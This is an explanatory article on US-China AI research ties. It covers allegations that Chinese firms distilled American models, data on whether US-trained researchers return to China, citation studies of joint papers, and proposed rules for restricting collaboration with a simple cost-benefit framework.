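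China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded the next day by urging the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and crediting China's progress in AI to its own technological strength, ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had responded differently, a US official told Reuters. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments.

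Both governments accept that distillation is a normal technique, and it isn't illegal in itself. The dispute is mostly about permission and scale. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and the agencies say the Chinese companies broke those terms.

It is also unclear how much the practice has helped. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Checking whether Chinese models fall further behind after American companies block the accounts would be a partial test, because tighter chip controls in the same months could have the same effect.

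The agencies recommended that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. None of these measures involves conferences or joint papers. Moonshot could still send questions to Claude even if every American professor stopped working with colleagues in China.

### Does the United States train its rival's researchers?

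People who return to China take their skills with them, and this may be the most valuable thing that research contact gives away. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers were still in the United States after six years, while ten were in China and three were elsewhere. The 100 were everyone in an earlier sample of 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors who had taken their first degree in China and was at an American institution.

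Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of those in companies worked for one of seven American technology giants, such as Google or Nvidia, and three people had founded American start-ups. In this group, the United States was mostly training its own researchers.

But the ten who left are more important than such a small number might suggest. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at big technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot, made the Kimi models. Someone who worries about training a rival could reasonably argue that Yang alone matters more than many engineers at Google.

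But barring all 100 from the start would have deprived the United States of nearly nine researchers who stayed for each one who went to China. Nobody could have identified the future founders in advance with much confidence. A ban also would not have stopped Chinese AI from developing, since more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked abroad.

The study also misses researchers who had trained in the United States but gone home before 2019, because it began with those who were in the country that year. The true share of American-trained researchers who end up in China could therefore be higher than one in ten. With a sample of 100, the share of the wider group who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

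Restrictions can also push people to leave. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Chen's *Reverse Brain Drain* examines American funding cuts and visa rules, along with Chinese recruitment offers, as possible reasons for scientists to move.

The most famous example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. American officials took away his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist ties and kept him under partial house arrest for years. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. His case is extreme, but it shows how a measure meant to prevent leaks can cause a much bigger leak.

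Sheehan and Zhuang see signs, though the data are limited, that a growing share of China's best AI researchers never leave China. If so, the United States is losing researchers who would probably have stayed if they had come, and China's government is keeping them at home, as it wanted, without having to stop anyone at the border.

### Are joint papers better?

AlShebli and colleagues tried to measure what the two countries gain by working together. They defined a paper's impact as the number of citations it received in its first two years. A simple comparison would be misleading, because joint papers tend to have more authors, and the Chinese-led ones more often come from leading institutions. They therefore matched each joint paper with papers from the same year that had the same team size and the same institution for the last author:

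citation advantage = (citations of joint papers − citations of matched papers) ÷ citations of matched papers

For example, a 2018 Stanford-led paper with five authors, one of them in Beijing, would be compared with other five-author Stanford papers from 2018 that had no co-author in China.

Chinese-led papers with American co-authors had more impact than the papers they were matched with throughout 2000–2021. For American-led papers, having a Chinese co-author made no difference in the first decade but was associated with a significant advantage in the last five years. *The Trap of Securitizing Science* (Shih and Wagner, 2024) reports that joint papers are also cited more across science as a whole.

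These results don't prove that working together makes research better, because stronger researchers may be more likely to collaborate. Suppose strong projects get 20 citations and ordinary ones get 10, whoever the partners are. If 70% of joint projects and 50% of other projects are strong, joint projects will average 17 citations and the others 15. Joint projects would have a 13% advantage even though the partners had added nothing.

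AlShebli and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing papers with the same last author. The advantage remained, so it can't come only from better professors choosing to collaborate. But a professor may save the most promising projects for a foreign partner, or work only with the best students in the other country, and the comparison wouldn't account for either.

They also found that joint papers appeared more often at five leading AI conferences. Reviewers there don't see the authors' names, so famous names should help less than they do with citations. But here too, the projects may have been stronger from the start.

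Aghion and colleagues provide better evidence. They found a 6% drop in citations among researchers in China who had relied on American co-authors. This evidence is better because the drop followed a political change, not a choice of project. The comparison covers many fields, but it suggests that at least part of the advantage comes from working together.

The United States may even have more to lose than China. AlShebli and colleagues found that American-led papers had the most impact when the partner was China, while Chinese-led papers had more impact with partners in several other countries, including Britain and India, than with American partners. They treat this result as tentative, and their data end before ChatGPT's release.

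Citations can't settle the security question, because a paper that helps an army may be cited as often as one that helps a hospital, and both count as gains.

### Between open and closed

Most proposals for a compromise keep some research open and control the rest, but they draw the line in different places.

The committee's preferred bill, the SIRA Act, would restrict collaboration based on the partner's institution. Introduced in May 2026, it would bar researchers from using federal money to work with anyone on a US government restricted list. The ban would cover joint papers, data sharing and even the joint supervision of students, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that such broad legislation could stifle legitimate, unclassified research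 and make it harder to out-innovate China, according to a commentary by Zhang Mengran in the same newspaper.

Others would sort collaborations by risk. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, propose that scientists agree on risk categories, up to collaborations too risky to go ahead. Researchers could then make their own decisions without having to interpret vague federal advice. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests starting with fields where both countries could gain a lot and cooperation could survive a political crisis.

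On the Chinese side, researchers at Fudan University call for continuous dialogue with clear boundaries between security and development, according to Chen (2026), in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?*

In one hypothetical case, an American professor wants to use federal money to study medical scans with a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong, which is on the Pentagon's list. In another, a professor wants to study drone swarms with a small Chinese company that is on no list. A rule based on lists would stop the first project and allow the second, while a rule based on topics would do the reverse.

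Lists of restricted partners are easier to apply than restrictions by topic, since a university can look up a name in a minute. Restrictions by topic match the danger more closely, but sensitive topics are hard to define in AI, where a method for training models cheaply could be used in a chatbot or in military planning. A sensible rule might combine the two, banning collaboration only when it involves both a listed partner and a sensitive topic, and requiring a review when it involves just one.

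### How to tell whether a rule worked

A rule has worked if the leaks it prevented would have done more harm than the lost research would have done good. Suppose the government could end 80 collaborations, each worth 1 unit to the United States, and four of them would leak something important. Officials could end all 80, which would prevent all four leaks but lose 80 units, or end only the 20 that look riskiest, which would prevent three leaks and lose 20 units.

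| Harm from each leak | Net benefit of ending all 80 | Net benefit of ending the riskiest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | −40 | +10 |
| 50 units | +120 | +130 |
| 100 units | +320 | +280 |

The broad ban is better only if each leak does more than 60 units of harm. This may be why people who think mainly about nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles often want broad bans, while those who think about ordinary computer science prefer narrow ones. They may agree about how often leaks happen but disagree about how much harm each one does.

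The harm from a leak depends on how much sooner the other side got something than it would have on its own. If a Chinese laboratory would have found a method two months later anyway, stopping the collaboration would have delayed it by two months. To estimate the delay, researchers could compare Chinese universities that the Pentagon added to its list with similar ones that it left off, to see whether the listed ones made slower progress on the technologies in question. They would also have to check whether the listed universities had found partners in Europe instead.

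The harms of restricting contact are easier to study than the benefits. Anyone can count papers, citations and departures, but evidence that a ban slowed a weapons programme is likely to be secret. Public studies may therefore make restrictions look worse than they are. Officials who read about leaks every week may make the opposite mistake, because they seldom hear about the discoveries that a ban prevented.

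The Pentagon could make the comparison fairer by publishing details of the more than 80 collaborations that its reviews ended. For each one, it could give the field, the type of partner, and whether the Chinese side had received anything that wasn't going to appear in a paper. If most involved military technology and unpublished data, that would support the reviews much more strongly than the total alone does.
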